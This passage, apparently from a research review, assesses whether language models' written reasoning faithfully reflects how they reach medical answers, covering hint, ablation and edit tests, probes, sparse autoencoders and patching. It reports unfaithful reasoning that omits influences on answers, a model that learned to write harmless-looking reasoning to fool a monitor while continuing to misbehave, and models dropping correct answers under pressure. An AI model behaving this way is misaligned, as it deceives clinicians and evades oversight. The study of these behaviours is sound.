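Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests misclassify incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out some of what influenced an answer, but what it includes may still be accurate. They ran hint tests on three small models from 2024 and 2025, using general-knowledge and science questions. The usual rule counts an explanation as unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. By that rule, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful in every setting.

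They then replaced all the reasoning in these cases with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it did not mention the hint. Further analysis suggested that a hint can bias which steps the model writes, and that those steps can then lead to the hinted answer.

They also generated 128 replies to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies would mention the hint:

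faithful@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of replies that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k replies from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, the figure for Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at 16 replies, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra replies made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's metadata or in a pattern of black squares marking the answer.

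Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the chance that at least one of k replies mentions the hint must rise with k whenever a mention is possible. If each reply had a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 replies would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. A doctor normally reads one reply, which would still omit the hint 90% of the time.

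Part of this dispute is over the definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of it, while Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness separately. The distinction is useful to a developer, who might fix an incomplete explanation by asking for more detail. It is less useful to the doctor in the invented case, who needed to know about the omitted letter. Zaman and Srivastava's stronger point is that an omitted hint does not prove that the rest of the text played no part in the answer.

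### Ablation tests on medical questions

For their ablation test, Afolabi and colleagues asked the same three models to give up to five reasoning steps, each with a phrase copied exactly from the question. They then replaced one copied phrase at a time in the question with "[REDACTED]". Only 10% to 12% of these redactions changed the answer, and the researchers conclude that few of the stated steps were individually necessary.

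The procedure removes evidence from the question, not a step from the reasoning, and it may not remove much. In the paper's example, a six-month-old boy has light skin, silver hair, large bubbles containing microbes inside his white blood cells and "recurrent bacterial infections". Redacting that last phrase removes almost no information, because the next sentence still mentions several hospital stays for bacterial infections. An unchanged diagnosis therefore doesn't show that the infections had little influence on the model's answer.

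In Afolabi and colleagues' figures, redaction lowered average accuracy from 92% to 90% for GPT-5, from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. They nevertheless report that redactions helped more often than they harmed, which they interpret as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. For GPT-5, redaction corrected a wrong answer 31% of the time and spoiled a right one 5% of the time, but the model had initially answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly, so on average it lost 4.6 right answers and gained 2.5.

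Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a similar test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model cited clinical concepts, typically five, as the basis for its answer. The researchers deleted one concept at a time from the question and counted it as causally necessary if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts met that standard.

In the worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart in an abnormal position. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question is what further tests are likely to find. GPT-4o mini chose low parathyroid hormone. Its stated reasoning was that the girl had DiGeorge syndrome, which results from a missing piece of chromosome 22.

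| Concept in GPT-4o mini's explanation | Answer after deletion | Conclusion of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal physical features | Unchanged | Not used |
| Heart abnormality | Changed to a sign of blocked bowel | Necessary |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Not used |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Necessary |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed | Necessary |

Three of the five concepts count as necessary, giving a score of 0.60. But the newborn's case description, as printed, mentions neither DiGeorge syndrome nor underactive parathyroid glands. GPT-4o mini inferred both, so there was nothing in the description to delete. Low parathyroid hormone is one of the answer options, but deleting it would have removed the original answer. Bolla and colleagues do not explain what they deleted for these two concepts. If both are excluded, one of the remaining three concepts counts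 as necessary.

An answer can also change for no medical reason. The researchers reworded the newborn's case in three ways that were meant to preserve its content, and one of these changed the answer to a different chromosome disorder. They did the same for every question, which gives a useful comparison:

| Model (year of release) | Answers changed by deleting a cited concept | Answers changed by harmless rewording |
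|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled version (2025) | 33% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash (2026) | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (2024) | 28% | 51% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 25% | 16% |
| MedGemma-27B (2025) | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (2026) | 13% | 14% |

For three of the six models, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a supposedly important concept. The test therefore probably counts some instability as causal necessity. A model that picked one of five options at random would change its answer after 80% of deletions and easily outscore all six.

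Cited concepts were necessary 21.2% of the time when the answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models tend to be right when the evidence is strong, and strong evidence still supports the answer when one finding is removed. Wrong answers are more often close calls, which any change can reverse. This also fits Bolla and colleagues' finding that the models that answered a question most consistently had the fewest necessary concepts.

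### Redundant evidence

Redundancy can badly mislead an ablation test. Suppose the invented patient is also confused and has low blood pressure, and that a model follows a known rule of recommending intensive care if at least two of three danger signs are present: rapid breathing, confusion and low blood pressure. The model's explanation lists all three signs and is faithful by construction. Deleting any one sign leaves two, so the recommendation stays the same and none of the three appears necessary.

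If the patient had only rapid breathing and confusion, deleting either one would change the recommendation, so both would count as necessary. The rule and the quality of the explanation are the same in both cases, but the score goes from 0% to 100%. A Shapley value would avoid the zero by averaging over smaller sets of findings, and would give each of the three signs a third of the credit. An ablation test could also avoid it by deleting findings in pairs.

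Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) make the same criticism of single-step redaction in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. The method cannot distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information elsewhere in the question. Afolabi's team accepts that its test misses interactions between steps. The low percentages in both ablation studies therefore show that individual findings were seldom decisive, but the models may still have used them.

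*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a more careful design. Another language model rewrites the question with a concept realistically changed, and a statistical model estimates how much each concept affects the answer. The researchers compare these effects with the importance that the explanations imply, using 50 responses to each question to reduce the influence of random variation. On MedQA, GPT-3.5, released in 2022, scored 0.50 for how well the two matched, but the 90% interval ran from 0.18 to 0.77. On one example question, GPT-4o scored 0.13 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also from 2024, scored −0.27. Clinical test results tended to have large effects on the answers, but the explanations did not consistently reflect this. The estimates are uncertain, but this finding is harder to attribute to redundancy because these concepts did influence the answers.

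### Edits to the question and to the reasoning

Researchers can also edit information instead of deleting it. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions using 30 kinds of edit, which produced about 364,000 answers. Thirteen kinds of edit altered the question, for example by changing a patient's age or sex, turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or replacing "mild" with "severe".

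Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic" in the question, the model's reasoning still referred to acute mountain sickness and its answer stayed the same. A reader can spot this error because the reasoning refers to a different condition from the one in the question.

For the 11 models whose weights are public, Xu and colleagues recorded both the reasoning and the answer after 10,615 edits to age, sex, symptoms or severity:

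| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

They use the 72.9% figure as their main measure of reasoning that no longer matches the question. Their program searched for the new word and might have missed paraphrases, but using a language model to assess the reasoning by its meaning gave 74.3%.

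However, an unchanged answer was usually acceptable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% of them, neither found that the edit had clearly made another answer correct. An explanation can be faithful without mentioning a patient's sex if sex has no bearing on the right drug. The 72.9% therefore includes both harmless omissions and real misreadings like the one about mountain sickness, and the study does not report how many there are of each.

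The 16.6% may be the more worrying figure, because in those cases the edit changed the answer but the reasoning did not mention it, much as in a hint test. The researchers set the models to choose the most probable token at every step, so random sampling cannot explain the change. Of all the answers that changed, about 85% had reasoning that did not mention the edit, with or without Meditron-7B, the least stable model. When two answers are almost equally probable, an edit's wording alone can change which one the model gives, but a doctor reading the explanation would not learn that either.

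The clinicians rated 75 of the changed answers, and in 10 cases both judged that the new answer could have harmed a patient. In one example, changing the age or sex of a patient with signs of sepsis led a model to treat the case as non-urgent.

The other 17 kinds of edit changed the reasoning but not the question. Tamera Lanham and colleagues introduced tests of this type in 2023, on the grounds that if a model relies on its written steps, damaging them should affect the answer. Xu and colleagues cut the text short, deleted or reordered steps, changed numbers or inserted irrelevant sentences, then had the model continue. The median change in average accuracy across the 14 models was about zero, and for 11 of them the change was no more than 1.6 percentage points.

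Many of these edits were mild. An inserted sentence might be a remark about the order of arithmetic operations, and the program that changed numbers could pick any number in the text, even a step label. The question also remained visible, so the model could work out the answer again. Reversing the most important clinical claim would have been a stronger test of whether the reasoning affected the answer.

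Xu and colleagues avoided these problems by comparing nine of the models' answers with and without written reasoning. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly, and three models did more than 10 points worse when they reasoned first. For these models and questions, then, the written steps were not needed to find the answer.

This result may reflect the questions as much as the models. Many exam questions test recall, and a model that can recall the answer does not need intermediate steps. Stated reasoning may well matter more for the dose calculation, or for a decision that combines several results from a long record. Xu and colleagues use "decorative" in their title to mean that the text does not cause the answer. This is a weaker claim than saying that the text misdescribes the cause, and they note that decorative text may still help a reader check the answer.

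### Ratings by physicians and lay readers

Good ratings from readers cannot settle whether a model's stated reasoning drives its answer. Afolabi and colleagues had the same three models answer 30 medical questions posted on Reddit, and asked five physicians and ten lay people to rate the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. For medical accuracy, the physicians gave GPT-5 an average of 4.03, Claude 3.65 and Gemini 3.49. Their scores for logical consistency were almost identical across the three models, between 4.02 and 4.10.

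The lay readers saw less difference between the models overall and rated GPT-5 lowest for ease of understanding. They tended to find GPT-5's replies harder to follow when physicians considered those replies more accurate and complete. The researchers had limited the length of Claude's replies, which may have lowered its ratings for completeness.

The physicians had only the text to rate, so they could judge plausibility but not faithfulness, although the study presents their ratings as assessments of faithfulness. They flagged silent corrections of errors in at most 3.3% of ratings for any model, but they could only flag contradictions visible in the text.

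In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) score an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness separately. They estimate plausibility partly by comparing the explanation with one written by an expert, and faithfulness with tests such as changing the input. In one example, Gemma 7B, a small model from 2024, explained whether surgeons should transplant kidneys from elderly donors into young recipients. Its explanation scored 0.87 for plausibility and 0.47 for faithfulness.

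### Newer models and attempts to improve faithfulness

The medical results come mostly from models that developers have since replaced. Afolabi tested three models, all from 2025. Nearly all of Xu's models were from 2023 or 2024. The newest was Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, and the team stored only its answers. Bolla tested six models, including two from early 2026, but not the two largest commercial rivals to GPT-4o mini. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a late-2026 model leaves a hint out of its stated reasoning. The faults in the tests don't depend on the model's age, so they would also affect a new study that used the same designs.

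Training a model to reason at length seems to help somewhat. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same reasoning training. In Xu's study, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 left both its reasoning and its answer unchanged in 50.9% of cases, one of the lowest rates. But in another 35.8% of cases, more than twice the average, it changed its answer without mentioning the edit. HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained specifically for medical reasoning, did no better than the ordinary models.

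Prompt instructions had even less effect. Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B to make the final answer follow from the written steps, and to revise the steps until it did. The models' sensitivity to edits barely changed.

Rewarding models instead for reasoning that looks faithful can backfire. In a 2025 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found signs of misbehaviour in its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Zaman and Srivastava similarly worry that models trained to pass hint tests may learn to mention hints without describing the rest of their reasoning any more accurately.

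## Reading a model's internal activity

A model that has learned to write harmless-looking reasoning still has to compute its answer internally, and researchers with a copy of the model can look for that computation. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes it to the next layer. The model's advice about a patient depends on these lists, which are called activations.

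A concept can be present in a model's activations without affecting its advice. If a language model reads the invented pneumonia patient's chart, its activations will almost certainly contain information about asthma, because the chart mentions it. To show that the model used this information, researchers have to change it and see whether the advice changes. They could alter the activations, but deleting the word "asthma" from the chart would be simpler. Altering activations is more useful when there is no single word to delete, such as when the model infers a patient's race from scattered clues.

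### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. They run the model on many patient notes, label each note for the concept, and fit

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a probability. If the probe predicts the labels of new notes, the activations contain information about the concept.

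Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, looked for internal features that predict a patient's race in two sizes of Gemma 2, an open-weight model Google released in 2024. They used hospital discharge summaries from patients who had described themselves as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The feature that a probe ranked as most predictive separated the two groups by itself with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one (0.5 is chance).

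These figures show that the activations contained information about race. That information may simply have come from the illnesses described in the notes, since some are more common in one group than the other. Evidence that the model used it would require showing that removing the probe's direction, w, from the activations changes the model's recommendation. Removing a random direction of the same size should have much less effect.

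### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only concepts that somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder looks for candidates without labels. It is a second, smaller network with an encoder that turns an activation x into a longer list c, and a decoder that uses c to build a reconstruction x̂ of the original. Training minimises

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in c, weighted by α, which pushes most entries to zero or near it. Some versions instead keep only the k largest entries. A feature is one entry in c together with the direction the decoder adds to the activation when that entry is active. On the standard account, single numbers in an activation mix several concepts, and researchers hope each feature will match just one.

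To see the effect of the penalty, suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the decoder has three directions: asthma (1, 0), rapid breathing (0, 1) and referral letter (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from 3 units of asthma and 4 of rapid breathing, with a penalty of 7α, or from 5 units of referral letter, with a penalty of 5α. The objective favours the second, even if the chart lists both findings and contains no letter. An exact match like this is unlikely in activations with thousands of numbers, but the objective still favours short descriptions, and the shortest may not match how the model works.

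The features also need names, which can be wrong. Ahsan and Wallace found that one Gemma feature, listed in a public database as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes. They had another language model write new descriptions from clinical text.

Several groups have applied the method to medical models. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses it to study why MedGemma 4B, which answers questions about medical images, changes some answers when a question is reworded. About 77 of some 16,000 features are active for each token, so a person could plausibly inspect them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 features could recover up to 87.8% of an image model's performance on later tasks. Those 10 features hold most of the useful information, but the original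 model may not rely on them. *MedSAE* (2025), which covers chest X-rays, concludes that medical experts still need to check whether such features are clinically relevant and safe to use.

*Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) argues for using the method on language models in medicine. It is a viewpoint article in *JMIR AI* and reports no data or experiments. In its hypothetical example, a model diagnoses acute heart failure while features for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart are active. Metzger and colleagues suggest that the diagnosis becomes more meaningful if features for a raised blood marker and a weakly pumping heart are active too. But those features could be active simply because the chart reports the results. To find out whether the diagnosis depends on them, someone would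 have to switch them off and see whether it changed.

Metzger and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders as "post hoc auditing tools rather than clinical validation tools". They note that physicians may disagree about what to call a feature, with one naming it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina". Each layer of interest needs its own autoencoder, and they estimate the computing cost of each at $1,000 to $4,000, although their own upper figures of 3,000 processor hours at $4 an hour would give $12,000.

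### Changing an internal state

Interventions give more direct evidence of what information a model uses. In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from a model's run on one text and insert it while the model processes another. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this with OLMo-7B, an open model, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. When they asked it to invent patients with multiple sclerosis, 94% were women, compared with about 76% of real patients in the United States. They then copied the activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted it as the model processed the last part of the disease's name.

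They measured the effect at each layer with a rewrite score:

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

Here p is the probability of the word "Male" before the patch and p* the probability after it. If p were 6% and p* were 53%, the score would be 0.5, half the largest possible increase. The score was highest in a middle layer. Patching there had little effect at the original strength, but doubling the copied activation made every invented patient male and left the rest of the description largely intact. Race was harder to change, apparently because information about it is spread over more layers.

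The team also removed gendered words from 1,000 real hospital summaries of women with anxiety and used patching to assign a gender. OLMo then judged patients to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often when the patch was female than when it was male. In a similar test of race, the rate was 8.25 points higher for Black patients than for white ones. Both gaps varied considerably with the prompt's wording (±2.2 and ±5.8).

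A successful patch shows that a model can respond to a concept. It is less certain that the model normally does, especially if the patch has to be twice its natural strength, because the model may never produce such a state by itself. Better evidence would be that removing the concept from an ordinary case changes the answer, while removing an unrelated concept does not.

Ahsan and Wallace tried both adding and removing a race feature in two Gemma models. The feature responded to words such as "African-American", but also to incarceration, gunshot wounds and cocaine. When they strengthened it and asked the models whether the patient in each of 500 hospital summaries was at risk of becoming belligerent, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening features for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller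 model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race as a factor. In one example, the model stated that the patient was African American, as the prompt required, but justified its "yes" with stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. This is strong evidence that the reasoning omitted something that had changed the answer, but weaker evidence that the omitted factor was race. A feature that responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police may also represent violence, and the comparison with white patients does not separate race from violence.

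For the removal test, the researchers asked Gemma to invent patients with particular conditions and counted how many were Black:

| Condition | No intervention | Prompt warned against stereotypes | Race feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Removing race features worked much less well on realistic tasks, in which Gemma looked for evidence of a condition in a patient's notes or decided whether to give pain relief. Changing only the stated race shifted the model's preference for "yes" over "no" in all five comparisons. Yet removing seven race features from the smaller model, or nine from the larger one, changed that preference by no more than 2.9%. The racial gap stayed the same in three comparisons, and in the one with the largest gap, on uterine fibroids, it fell by only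 0.05 from 0.51 on a log-odds scale.

An internal ablation test, like a deletion from the question, can therefore miss a cause because the information may reach the answer by another route. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is more dispersed in realistic tasks and entangled with clinical concepts. The autoencoder may also have failed to capture part of it. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that neurons linked to race and ethnicity are consistently active and influential on specialised text, so other models or other internal units may give a clearer result. Telling Gemma not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five comparisons but overcorrected in the one on cocaine.

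In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues wrote that their review had found no clinical work that intervened on internal representations to trace causes, or that measured the gap between internal and stated reasoning. This description of the field was already out of date, because both studies of race and gender had appeared in 2025 and the belligerence test had compared an internal change directly with the written reasoning. The review was not exhaustive, and only one person screened its sources. *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering* (Liu, Liu and Wright, 2026) also used sparse autoencoders to study errors in medical reasoning. However, the belligerence test created its gap by pushing the model into an artificial state, so it cannot show how often the stated reasoning leaves out a real cause in ordinary use.

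### Translating activity into text

A clinician could hardly read 16,000 features, and newer tools describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed one at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They start with two copies of the model. One learns to turn an activation h into a description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The score is

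1 − (average reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have already helped developers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training examples that paired English prompts with replies in other languages. The tool can also reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender, which would be useful for tracing demographic effects in medicine. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed and tested it on general-purpose models.

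The question of faithfulness also applies to translations, because they too are text from a language model. Training rewards descriptions from which the activation can be rebuilt, but does not directly reward truth. Some descriptions contain false details. For example, the translation of a passage about a royal dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The researchers find that the general theme is usually right and that claims repeated over neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. But a translation that captures the theme of a patient's chart and names the wrong drug could be dangerous, so a hospital should not treat a translation as an authoritative reason for a treatment recommendation. A score of 0.8 also leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, which could include a finding that decided the advice.

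Even a true translation may describe information that the model does not use in its answer. In the invented pneumonia case, a translation that mentioned the referral letter's suggestion of home treatment would not prove that the letter determined the advice. To test this, researchers could change "home" to "hospital" in the translation, convert both versions back into activations, and add the difference to the model's internal state. A change in the advice would be evidence that the model could act on the suggestion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test on a poem, editing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and the edit succeeded about half the time. A successful edit supports a translation better than plausibility alone, but a failed one would be hard to interpret because the plan may also exist in other layers or tokens.

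A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, lists words that correspond to concepts in a model's middle layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

Developers have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that Anthropic's team had moved from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is a growing need to find out why models have misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

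The need to read models' internal activity may be growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A doctor who reads only such a model's written reasoning may see less of what produced its advice.

### Options for a hospital without the weights

All these methods require access to activations, which a hospital normally cannot get if it only exchanges text with a commercial model. The hospital could run an open model itself. Sparse autoencoders for Gemma are public, and Anthropic's researchers have released translation tools for popular open models, but the results would not transfer safely to a closed product. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues chose OLMo because they could not inspect GPT-4, and they first checked that OLMo exaggerated the same link between women and multiple sclerosis. The two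 models could still produce that exaggeration differently.

Changing the input requires no special access to the model. When the same team stated the patient's gender or race in the prompt, predicted depression risk differed by 3.6 points for gender and 4.3 points for race, in the same direction as with patching. The gender difference was almost the same size as with patching, but the racial difference was about half as large, perhaps partly because the prompts differed. A hospital could run this comparison on a closed model in an afternoon. It might miss bias that appears only when the model infers race from other details, and an internal test would be most useful in those cases.

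The hospital would need the supplier's help to do that. It could specify the concept, the patient cases and an unrelated concept for comparison, then ask the supplier to alter both concepts separately inside the version of the model that the hospital uses and report every change in the advice. A list of active features or a fluent translation of the model's internal activity would not show what the model used to produce its advice, though either would be easier to supply.

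## Questioning the system in conversation

A hospital that cannot inspect a commercial model's internal activity can still question the model in words. A clinician might respond to the 8% for the invented pneumonia patient by asking "Why?", "What if the patient had no asthma?" or "Are you sure?" Chat software can answer all three fluently, but the value of each answer depends on how the software produced it.

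### Three designs for answering

A free-text assistant generates its answer as new text, whether the advice was its own or, as here, came from a separate predictive model. Nothing makes it query that model again.

A tool-calling assistant uses a language model to translate the user's question into a command. It runs the command on the predictive model, or on an explanation method such as SHAP, and reports the result.

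A trace-bound assistant may state only what a record of the computation supports. The knowledge-graph engine for dengue keeps such a record. For the pneumonia model, the record would list the intercept and each finding's contribution.

Here is how the three might answer the clinician in the invented case:

| Clinician's question | Free-text assistant | Tool-calling assistant | Trace-bound assistant |
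|---|---|---|---|
| Why 8%? | The oxygen level is steady and the patient is otherwise stable. | Compared with the average of 10%, asthma took off 8 points and rapid breathing added 6. | The log-odds started at −2.20. Asthma subtracted 0.90 and rapid breathing added 0.65, which gives 8%. |
| What if the patient had no asthma? | The risk would fall, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. | Without asthma, the model predicts 18%. | The record covers only this patient, with asthma. |
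| Are you sure? | You are right to ask. The risk may be closer to 15%. | A second run also gives 8%. | The recorded steps add up to 8%. |

The free-text answer about asthma is medically sensible but wrong about the model. A clinician who believed it would think the 8% already included added risk for asthma, when asthma had lowered the prediction by 10 points.

The other two assistants also have weaknesses. A second run that gives 8% shows only that the model is consistent, and the prediction may still be far too low for this patient. The trace-bound assistant has to run the model again before it can answer a "what if" question. It could also mislead by reporting that "rapid breathing raised the risk", which is in the record, while omitting the more important finding. Its designers would need to make it report every large contribution.

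### How TalkToModel works

TalkToModel is an influential tool-calling assistant for models that use tabular data. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, demonstrate it on a model that predicts diabetes. In one example, the user asks what would happen to the predictions for patients over 30 if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. A language model translates this into a command that selects those patients, adds 10 to each BMI and runs the diabetes model. The software blocks any token that would make the command invalid. The software, not the language model, then puts the resulting numbers into a prewritten template. The diabetes model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of the group as they are and 69.9% with the higher BMI.

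If the user asks which inputs mattered, TalkToModel runs SHAP and four versions of LIME. It slightly changes the inputs that each method ranks highest and calculates

(1/N) Σ | f(x) − f(x + εₙ) |

where f(x) is the original prediction, εₙ is the nth random change to the top-ranked inputs and N is the number of changes. It normally reports the method whose top inputs move the prediction most. The answer is still a post-hoc attribution, with the usual limits of SHAP and LIME.

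Errors can also arise when the software translates a question into a command. The best translator produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of the diabetes questions, but for only 51.2% of those that needed a command structure missing from its training examples. Current language models would probably do much better but could still make the same kind of mistake. If the software removed rapid breathing instead of asthma, it would report 4%, a correct answer to a question the clinician did not ask. TalkToModel's templates reduce this danger by restating the group and the change along with the result.

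### What a rerun can test

Anyone with access to a model can test a claim about what it would predict for an altered patient record by running it on that record. The claim "The risk would fall without asthma" fails this test because the model returns 18% when asthma is removed from the record.

A claim about why the model gave an answer is a claim about how it computed that answer, and different computations can produce the same outputs. Suppose a programmer replaced the pneumonia model with four stored numbers: 10% for neither finding, 4% for asthma, 18% for rapid breathing and 8% for both. "The model subtracted 0.90 for asthma" would be true only of the original, but both versions would give the same output on every possible rerun. Someone would have to inspect the model itself to tell them apart. Rerunning the model also cannot show why asthma looks protective, because that depends on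 the training records.

Some claims about reasons imply a prediction. If the score is low because of asthma, removing asthma from the input should raise it, and it does. This is only a partial test because redundant findings can hide a real influence, as they did in the ablation tests.

Rerunning a language model takes more care. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs. In one example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Because the original prompt produced no mistake in 4 of 30 replies, an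 edit that had no effect would still have seemed to work about 13% of the time if tested with a single rerun. The researchers' automated system runs 5 to 15 such experiments on each unexpected behaviour, for about $1 to $2 in total.

### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

Clinicians may ask the model for a forecast anyway, because typing a question is easier than editing a record. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested such forecasts from seven language models. One task was to decide whether a person had heart disease from their age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. The researchers ran each model on all 1,936 combinations of values, so they knew exactly where its answer changed. Then they asked the model what change to a person's details would have reversed its answer, and tried that change in a new conversation so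 that the earlier answer could not influence the result.

The models usually named a change that would reverse their answer, but it was much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always named one that worked, but on heart disease its changes exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the full range of the data. When the researchers asked for the smallest change, most of the models' changes were too small to reverse the answer. No model found the smallest sufficient change in more than 19% of the heart disease cases. In the paper's clinical example, a model's explanation to a doctor is that a man with a systolic pressure of 135 would have been at low risk with a pressure of 110, which could be true even if 130 would have been enough.

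These models date from 2024 and 2025. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) finds that larger models are better at naming changes to the input that would reverse their own answers. Guiding the models with rationales in the prompt made the proposed changes look more like human reasoning, but those changes reversed the model's answer less often.

A model's explanation can still help people predict its behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, three of them medical. A second model saw the answer to one case and predicted the first model's answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The researchers scored the benefit as

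(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The score is the share of errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 80% to 85% would give a score of 25%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37%. But 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer, and a clinician reading one explanation would have no way to tell whether it was one of these.

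Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations from older models help human readers too, at least on general-knowledge questions. For the language models that served as judges in the study, explanations written after the answer were about as useful as step-by-step reasoning.

Researchers disagree about whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider could not work out. In the 18-model study, a model's own explanations were more helpful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger, which the team takes as evidence of self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other's changes as well as the other predicted its own. The two results do not directly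 contradict each other, because the tasks were different and larger models might have more self-knowledge than these two.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave a strong outside model, Claude Opus 4.8, three tools for reading internal activity, including sparse autoencoders and translations of the activity into text, but none improved its predictions. The translations usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. For now, a hospital that wants to know how a model would respond to a different chart should test the model on that chart.

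### Giving way when challenged

"Are you sure?" adds no information about the patient, so it gives the model no medical reason to change its answer. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, applied three rounds of pressure to nine models that had begun with a correct answer to a medical question. They give detailed results for GPT-4o:

| Type of pressure | Correct answers that GPT-4o had abandoned after three rounds |
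|---|---|
| Repeated requests to check the answer | 16.2% |
| A claim that a wrong answer would be safer | 58.1% |
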